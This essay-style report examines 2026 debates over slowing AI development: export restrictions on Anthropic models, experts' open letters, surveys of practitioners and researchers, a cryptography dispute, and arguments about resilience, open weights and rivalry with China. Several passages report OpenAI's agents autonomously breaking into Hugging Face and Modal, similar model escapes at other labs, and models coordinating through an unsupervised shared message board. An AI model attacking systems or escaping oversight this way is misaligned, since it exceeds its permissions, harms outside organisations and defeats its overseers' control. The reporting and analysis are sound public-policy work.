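The number of signatures grew quickly. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 by the evening of June 14. SC Media later counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives, and the total eventually reached nearly 150. The signatories included senior figures from Sophos, Zoom and Adobe, as well as Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

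These people are well qualified, but many had a commercial interest. Sophos and Veracode, for example, sell security products and services that stronger models could improve, and a rule against models that find software flaws could affect their tools.

Some opponents of the order also disliked the letter. One of them, the security veteran Davi Ottenheimer, criticised some signers for playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat. This inconsistency matters because governments rely on the same experts to tell them when a model is dangerous.

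#### How the restriction ended

The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on June 30 after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The restriction had lasted 18 days. Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic added a classifier, a program that screens for attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

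The signers got the models back, but with another safeguard on top of protections they had already called "aggressive" in their letter. The letter's contribution is unclear because Anthropic was working with officials at the same time.

They did not get an open process for deciding such cases. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the order was still in force. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The administration was also setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Axios expected to review reports of jailbreaks. That might give later decisions a better technical basis, but several White House cyber staff had recently left.

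In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter called for "collective action" to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Sophos also signed it. Peterson, the company's chief technology officer, who had also signed the Stamos letter, presented this in *A call for collective action on cyber defense* as part of the company's long-standing belief in openness. The two positions are consistent, since a company that expects a wave of attacks within months has good reason to want the best defensive tools immediately.

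### What national security practitioners think

Defenders inside the government depend on these models too. In June, Defense One cited an official as saying that the NSA's red teams, which test systems by attacking them with permission, had lost access to Mythos. But national security practitioners also have to consider what an adversary could do with the same technology.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 cybersecurity professionals, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology with support from the Future of Life Institute. Most respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the US government. The team invited 350 people through professional networks and personal recommendations, offered $150 for completing the survey, and collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. About 32% of those invited completed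 it, a much higher rate than in the large surveys of AI researchers, but the team did not select them at random. The team acknowledges that respondents may be unusually interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though the questionnaire gave respondents plenty of opportunity to disagree with that position.

The question closest to a slowdown asked respondents to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, and they were divided. Of the 111 respondents, 38% chose a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. The difference between the safety and speed groups is only three or four people. Just 12% strongly prioritised safety, and 2% strongly prioritised speed.

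The median respondent estimated a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% put the chance at 10% or higher. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly presents the 33% as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape human control.

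Respondents also estimated the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050, and gave the highest risk they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their limit. The report says in one place that most respondents believe the risk exceeds their limit, but the 61% includes people whose estimate equals their limit and who may be content to continue.

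Only 10% wanted developers to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is close to rejecting what the frontier companies are trying to build. Yet most did not ask for slower development. They may have wanted fast progress on other kinds of AI, such as narrow tools for defence or intelligence analysis.

A smaller group of 42 also answered questions about cybersecurity. Only 16% of respondents named cybersecurity as an area of expertise, so some of the 42 must have answered outside their speciality. 81% thought AI was very likely to improve every kind of cyber defence listed, but 57% expected it to favour attackers in the near term. 85% wanted oversight in place before AI agents reached capabilities such as matching human experts at particular cyber tasks.

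Nearly all respondents (93%) favoured some regulatory standard, but they disagreed about which. The most popular choice was a mix of basic federal standards and rules for each sector (36%), followed by sector-specific standards alone (31%) and mandatory federal requirements across all sectors (26%). The press release describes all 93% as favouring mandatory regulation, although the word "mandatory" appeared only in the last survey option.

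This support for standards is compatible with the Stamos letter, whose signers objected to how the government had restricted the models but did not all object to regulation. However, an evidence-based process needs officials who can judge the evidence. The practitioners doubted that the government could test AI systems independently, a point Geller (2026) emphasised in *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*. They also worried that the government's dependence on industry expertise could let companies shape policy for their own benefit. The Commerce Department had this weakness in June, when it had to rule on a technical dispute between two large companies.

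### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research into cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

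The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses, which they said had "always existed" and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that the companies would not publish their methods and would switch systems by mid-2027.

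The argument for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Fable 5. A software company can often repair an ordinary flaw within days, but replacing a widely used encryption method can take years because so many devices and programs depend on it. Cryptographers already use a simple rule to think about the threat from quantum computers, and it applies here too. If information must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years, some secrets are at risk when

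*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose medical records must stay private for five years and a hospital needs three years to replace its encryption. If attackers will need six years to break the current encryption (*z*), records copied today are safe, because they no longer have to be private by then. But a record created and copied two years from now must stay private until year seven, and attackers could read it in year six. Keeping the weaknesses secret could increase *z* and give the hospital more time.

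Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, accepted the need for careful disclosure but argued against slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she warned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Under the rule, a pause at two American companies increases *z* only if nobody else is close to the same discovery. It could also increase *y*, because research that finds weak encryption methods helps show which replacements are safe.

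Like the Stamos letter, her argument assumes that restricting Americans does not restrict their adversaries. But the letter's signers could name public models with abilities similar to Fable 5's, whereas unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses. Rivals may therefore need some time to catch up, and organisations could use that time to replace their encryption. Keeping the findings secret would provide most of that time without halting the research, and both Goldwasser and the companies proposed something close to this.

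### Whether the two requests conflict

The pause that Cobalt's respondents wanted is compatible with the access that Stamos and his co-signers demanded when the two apply to different uses of AI. For example, a company can wait to connect a chatbot to its customer records while its security team uses Fable 5 to look for flaws in the company's software. At least 18% to 20% of Cobalt's respondents wanted a pause but saw AI mainly as a help to security, and they could easily support both.

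The requests conflict when the defensive tool is itself new and untested. Darktrace found that generative AI already plays a role in 77% of organisations' security systems. A tool that searches for flaws reads the company's software and lists its weakest points, so a leak from it could do more damage than a leak from an office chatbot. A strict deployment pause would cover this tool, so the security team would lose it just when they needed to catch up.

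Many teams already compromise by using AI but limiting what it can do alone. In Darktrace's survey, only 14% of security professionals let AI fix problems in their operations centre without a human involved. This guards against an untested tool taking a harmful action, but not against it leaking data.

The two sides still disagree about how a delay would be used. People who want a pause expect to use it to strengthen their defences, while the June signers expected attackers to use any delay to find more flaws. A company that stops adding AI features gives attackers fewer new systems to target but does not slow their search for flaws in existing ones. A pause is therefore easier to justify for new products than for tools that repair existing software. Cobalt's second survey came out before the government restricted Fable 5, and the Stamos letter recorded only those who agreed, so neither can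 show how many security professionals would make this distinction.

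## The case against slowing AI development

Practitioners who oppose slowing AI development often disagree about why. Some want much stricter regulation of AI companies but think fears of superintelligence are a distraction. Others expect society to absorb AI gradually, want anyone to be able to download powerful models, or worry that a rival country would overtake one that slowed down. The last two positions conflict because rival countries could download those models too.

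### Putting present harms first

The 2023 pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that warned about large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, four of the paper's authors rejected it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They argued that AI's harms are already here and result from "the acts of people and corporations". They said that companies exploit workers and take other people's data on a massive scale, that synthetic media spread prejudice and pollute public information, and that a few people gain more power. The pause would have left most of this untouched, since it allowed existing products to stay on the market.

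They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because they think such language leads people to trust chatbots uncritically and to hold software responsible instead of its builders. They rejected the idea that AI is "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

Gebru and three colleagues wanted laws that would require companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to *AI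 experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023).

Supporters of a slowdown can accept most of these proposals. The pause letter also called for liability and for watermarks on synthetic media, and Gebru and colleagues agreed about the watermarks. The factual disagreement is over whether AI could become capable enough to escape human control, a danger Gebru and colleagues called hypothetical.

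The events of 2026 count against them on that point. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell worked when the reply appeared. In a letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders later wrote that Anthropic and Meta had found similar escapes by their own models. AI models have also proved open mathematical conjectures, so dismissing concern about their capabilities as hype is no longer credible.

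However, the same incident supports the view that builders are responsible. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. That was a failure of supervision, and a law making builders accountable would address it whether or not anyone thinks of the agents as minds.

It is harder to tell whether fear of superintelligence draws attention away from other harms. The three main proposals before Congress concentrate on dangerous frontier models, as these critics might have feared. But present harms also became an election issue in 2026. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Americans in both parties were raising alarms about the farmland, water and electricity that data centres use. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*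 (2026) mentions that Anthropic also settled a $1.5 billion copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Politicians and courts have evidently managed to deal with both kinds of harm at once.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a slowdown for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but slowly. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

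They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades because a new method has to pass through several stages. Researchers invent it, companies build products with it, people and organisations adopt them, and the products spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, gives the example of an agent that books travel. Its developers have to learn from its failures in real use, and customers may not want it tested on them.

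Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, people will have time to adapt and can stay in control without drastic policies. In that case, they argue, measures designed to restrain a superintelligence would make things much worse. They consider it most likely that AI will be a normal technology, but do not give a probability.

#### Resilience instead of restriction

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026, acknowledges that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can misuse a model as soon as they get it. To address misuse, it proposes resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it.

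They prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary intervention, which has up to three features. It restricts activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen, it burdens companies and users who are not directly responsible for that harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued three weeks after the essay, had all three.

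Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities delays their spread by a few months at most, because openly available models soon match the best ones. Enforcing nuclear non-proliferation took governments enormous effort, even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. To make restrictions last, a government would have to control which models people could publish and perhaps where researchers could travel.

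In one essay, opponents of slowing AI development propose focusing instead on defences that work wherever an attack comes from. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help finding flaws in their systems, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders. The essay's main precedent is software that searches for security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, yet they became mainly a defensive technology because defenders adopted them and had better access to their own systems.

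That precedent is encouraging, but people still had to direct those tools and act on the results, whereas OpenAI's agents chose and attacked targets on their own. The claim about bottlenecks is also disputed, since advocates of a halt would enforce it by controlling the supply of advanced chips. Chips are a much bigger bottleneck for training a frontier model than for copying one, so the essay's argument is stronger against restricting existing models than against slowing work on new ones.

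#### What the 2026 essay concedes

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will study how society can adapt to AI. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time".

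They still favour resilience because they think the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They complain that AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore this because both assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They argue, for example, that if AI designs drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, a better model will not help patients much until someone speeds up the trials. They are just as critical of people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

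Their factual dispute with supporters of a slowdown is therefore about bottlenecks, including those inside AI research. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of research work by a factor *k*, while the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would be only ten times faster, because the other 10% would take as long as ever.

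The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects far faster progress. He predicts that full automation would produce an improvement like that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. That would be a speed-up of roughly 90 to 180 times, which is possible only if AI can accelerate about 99% of the work or more.

#### How the evidence divides

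Kapoor and colleagues find that AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a widening gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that in 2026 the share of AI research that AI could not yet do was still well above 1%.

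There is also good evidence that AI already does much of the rest. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI used a model to cut the cost of running its systems by 20%, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 designed a chip. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly, which is wise because a result from 2026 may not hold for long. Even a tenfold speed-up, far below what Hammond predicts, would overwhelm most regulators.

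Evidence on AI's spread through the economy is also mixed. In May 2026, US unemployment was below 5% and growth was average, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. By December, though, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) were warning in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that operators were adopting it faster than they could guard against the risks. That counts against the prediction of slow adoption, at least in this sector, but makes resilience more urgent.

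Hammond replies that society has had time to adapt only because humans were slow. People needed months to build each new model, and researchers used those months to test the last one and strengthen their defences. Automated research would remove this delay, so Hammond wants companies and governments to be able to restore it.

Slow institutions can also be an argument for slowing AI. If hospitals need ten years to make good use of today's models, delaying the next model by a year does them little harm and gives them more time to prepare for its dangers. The best counterargument is that a government powerful enough to impose the delay might abuse its power or never give it up. But resilience also depends on government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is not known for being good at these.

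### Keeping models open

On July 24, 2026, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models. Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* in Tom's Hardware. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined within days, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by August 3.

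The signatories argue that open models let start-ups, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, prevent a few companies from controlling it, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of a model once they release it. But they think closed models are dangerous too, because outsiders cannot detect their failures and attackers will have advanced AI whatever defenders are allowed to use. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give researchers and start-ups more computing power.

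The letter does not mention slowing AI development, so OpenAI could sign it and endorse *Pacing the Frontier* within the same few days without contradicting itself. In practice, though, open models make pacing harder. Pacing is easiest when a handful of companies control the frontier, and every capable open model gives more groups a starting point for catching up.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, opposes a slowdown outright for a related reason. In a June post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wants self-improving AI opened up and democratised as much as possible because he fears a dangerous imbalance of power. He suggests that anyone who wants a slowdown should stop the leading laboratory from using its best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to that model. He says the frontier would then not advance "by definition". It could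 still advance if another laboratory used the model to build a better one.

#### Whether openness favours defenders

Anthropic did not sign. In the company's July 27 reply, Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

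On the facts, he disputes the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years, far longer than fixing a typical software flaw. The open letter's argument is therefore much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, and its examples come from software.

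The attack on Hugging Face gave both sides evidence. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that security restrictions stopped commercial closed models from helping the company analyse the attackers' logs, so it used open models that it could run itself. Hugging Face and Modal, the two companies that the agents are known to have broken into, both signed the open letter, as did Corridor, where Alex Stamos works. However, OpenAI could restrict its models after the attack only because nobody else had copies of them.

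This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open models, but not that they need open copies of the most capable ones, since Hugging Face managed with models that were already available. Amodei proposes testing each model before its release, which would answer that question case by case, although he concedes that testing would work only if it were global and included even the Chinese government.

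Both positions should be treated with caution because companies on each side have commercial interests. Axios notes that Nvidia profits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while cheap open models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepare to sell shares. OpenAI signed anyway, so its business model does not fully explain its position. The signatories are organisations, so the list does not show how many of their engineers agree.

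### Losing ground to rivals

Some practitioners oppose a slowdown because the most responsible people might be the only ones to observe it. BCS, the British professional body for IT, called the pause proposed in 2023 unrealistic and said it "played into the hands of bad actors". That July it organised an open letter describing AI as "not an existential threat to humanity". More than 1,370 people signed the letter, according to Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*. The signers still wanted strong regulation of AI and professional standards for people who work on it.

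Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects to a pause even if everyone behaves responsibly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Amodei's objection to a pause also concerns rivals, since he fears that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI could gain permanent military superiority.

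The factual claim is that a rival would keep going and overtake whoever slowed down. How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Suppose one country is *L* months ahead, both countries normally advance at the same speed, and the leader slows to a fraction *f* of that speed. If its rival continues as before, the rival catches up after

*L* / (1 − *f*) months.

A country that slows AI development alone can delay its own progress by no more than the length of its lead, unless it is willing to fall behind. A country with a six-month lead, roughly what Scher and colleagues estimate for the United States, would use it up in six months if it stopped completely and in twelve if it slowed to half speed. At half speed it would make six months of progress in those twelve months, so the delay would be six months either way.

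Six months is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The leader can buy more time by slowing its rival as well. If the rival can manage only a fraction *r* of normal speed, the delay becomes

*L*(1 − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If the leader develops AI at half speed and its rival at three-quarters speed, a six-month lead lets the leader delay its progress by twelve months before the rival catches up. This helps explain why Anthropic supports pacing but also calls for keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

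Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that China is close behind. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says that Kimi K3, released on July 16, ranked among the most capable models anywhere. But a White House adviser accused its developer, Moonshot AI, of building it by copying an American model. If Chinese companies depend heavily on such copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. Chinese companies would then take longer to catch up than the first formula implies, and might never overtake American ones. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

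#### How supporters of a slowdown reply

According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". This would only prevent an extreme acceleration. A rival that had automated its own research could still overtake developers that slowed down, but other rivals would find it difficult.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that the American lead is too short and concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States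 resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This plan gives up part of the lead for a chance of agreement, so it makes most sense for someone who thinks that chance is reasonably good or that racing would probably end in disaster.

In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says the situation has become so dangerous that it is rational for a company to stop without waiting for its rivals, and that if one laboratory stops, others can follow more easily. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. For anyone who believes that the next model could escape everyone's control, building it before China does would not remove that danger.

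#### Reactions from Washington and Beijing

Politicians treated Amodei's September essay as a matter of national rivalry. On September 13, during a visit to Ireland, President Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said the government could introduce guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Superville and Tang point out that industry pioneers had raised the same concerns. Trump gave no technical reason to think they were wrong.

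The Chinese government was just as dismissive, describing the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook" (TechRadar, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and confrontation would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger, so Guo may have been objecting to that claim as much as to a slowdown.

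These statements express political interests rather than the assessments of people who build or study AI, but they matter because no international slowdown can work without both governments. They make an early agreement look unlikely but do not rule one out, since Chinese leaders also say they want cooperation. In July, President Xi Jinping called for "a symphony of global cooperation" on AI, a day after 29 countries agreed to found a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. Whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres is a much harder test of its willingness to cooperate, and neither Xi's speech nor Guo's reply addressed it.

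John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that he had suspected the companies' appeals were performative. After reading the news from Washington and Beijing, he decided that their sincerity almost didn't matter, because both countries had enormous incentives to continue. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals began to discuss limits once the consequences became serious enough.

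## Whether the open letters speak for AI researchers

Supporters and opponents of slowing AI have both published long lists of expert signatures, so the lists can't establish what AI researchers as a group want. Surveys are better evidence, and they do not show that most researchers want a slowdown. In the largest survey that covered the speed of AI progress, about a third of researchers preferred slower progress and slightly more preferred faster progress. But that survey was conducted in October 2023, and there appears to be no comparable one since the events of 2026.

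### The share of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

On July 28, 2026, the day the statement appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signers at three employers with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprints the results.

| Employer | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
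| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These figures are rough. Trask counted signers by searching the statement's website for each company's name, which could count some people twice. For example, some entries in the list that akrolsmir saved contain both "Google DeepMind" and "Google". The signers from Google also included people outside DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, but Google as a whole has far more than 10,219 employees. More people signed later, but even if all 1,324 signers in the total that Willison quoted in early August had worked for these three employers, the combined share would be only 5%.

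Many of the people in both columns are not researchers, so the 4.2% rate does not measure support among AI researchers. The signers included chief scientists, but also a recruiter, a content producer and a public-sector account executive. Many gave no job title, and 267 gave no name. If Anthropic had 2,000 researchers and 400 of them signed, the rate among its researchers would be 20%, about twice the rate for its whole staff.

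Counting the other 95.8% as opponents would be just as wrong. The share of employees who sign a statement is the share who agree with it multiplied by the chance that someone who agrees will sign. If half the staff at each company agreed, about one in five of those who agreed signed at Anthropic and about one in 15 at OpenAI. So the companies' signing rates could differ because of how widely the statement circulated or how comfortable people felt about signing, rather than because staff held different views.

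Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, and thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff. The senior signatures are good evidence that some of the most senior people at these companies are concerned about automated research. They are weaker evidence that senior researchers are more concerned than junior ones, since the organisers may have asked more senior researchers to sign. Because signatories asked only for the means to slow AI development, even if every researcher had signed, this would not have shown that they wanted to use those means.

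### What researchers said about speed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Katja Grace runs the survey for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. According to the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), respondents answered from October 5 to 24, 2023, about seven months after the pause letter.

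One question asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred speed | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster progress. Most of the survey's questions went to a random subset of respondents. If 1,000 people answered this one, the margin of error for the difference would be about five points, so the 3.7-point gap would be too small to show which group was larger. The median answer was the current speed. About one respondent in 20 wanted much slower progress, the option closest to a pause.

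The instruction that all projects would slow down equally removed the common objection that rivals would overtake whoever slowed. Someone who opposed a slowdown by one country could still choose "somewhat slower". The question was also about what would make people optimistic, not what governments should do. For both reasons, 34.7% is probably higher than the share of researchers who would have supported a real policy to slow AI in 2023.

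Many respondents wanted more work on safety without wanting less work on everything else. In the same survey, 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more.

These answers are now three years old, and AI has changed a lot since then. The respondents thought it would be 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By 2026, AI models were already proving open mathematical conjectures.

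"Current speed" may also mean something different now. If AI is advancing faster than in 2023, as Amodei says, then the 61.6% who preferred that year's speed or a slower one were choosing a pace slower than today's. Some of them may now want a slowdown, while others may have grown used to faster progress or like its results.

Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that the survey had run again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

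### Researchers' views on halting work on AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its members about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The panel responsible worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53% were from North America.

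According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of these respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. The majority's choice does not imply support for slowing down, because a company can say it is pursuing AGI while keeping risks and benefits in balance.

RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that a notable minority of respondents wanted to halt AGI research until there were ways to control such systems fully. Most respondents either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Those who thought a halt was unenforceable may still have wished it were possible.

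The respondents' technical expectations may also have affected their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who expects those methods to fall short of AGI has little reason to halt work on them for fear of it, but might reconsider if the methods kept improving.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automated AI research, the central danger in *Pacing the Frontier*, among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

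Twenty-five people are too few to represent a profession, but the split between companies and universities may explain why the letters and surveys give different impressions. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worked for AI companies, while most respondents to the AAAI and University College London (UCL) surveys worked in universities or research organisations.

### The chance of extinction

Advocates of a halt often cite the survey by Grace and colleagues for its estimates of catastrophe rather than its answers about the speed of AI progress. Nearly all respondents estimated the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as extinction, if machines came to outperform humans at every task. Each then received one of three more specific questions at random.

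| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-term outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or such a loss | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
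| AI advances causing extinction or such a loss within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents disagreed more widely than the averages suggest. On the question about AI advances with no time limit, a minority gave very high numbers, which made the mean three times the median, and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. Many people were also both hopeful and worried. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

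The wording of the question also affected the answers. The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general and 10% for extinction from losing control of AI, even though the second is one form of the first and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The means differed much less than the medians, which can jump from 5% to 10% because people tend to give round numbers.

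Researchers who saw a high risk did not always want to slow down. Of those asked about AI advances with no time limit, 47% gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only 34.7% of respondents preferred slower progress. If the people who received each question were typical of the whole sample, at least 12% of researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of catastrophe and still did not want AI to slow down. Some may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or expected faster progress to help with safety.

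### The dispute over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction. They argue that this treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides the uncertainty and variety in their concerns. When the team instead asked researchers to name their greatest worry, only 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "our survey suggests not".

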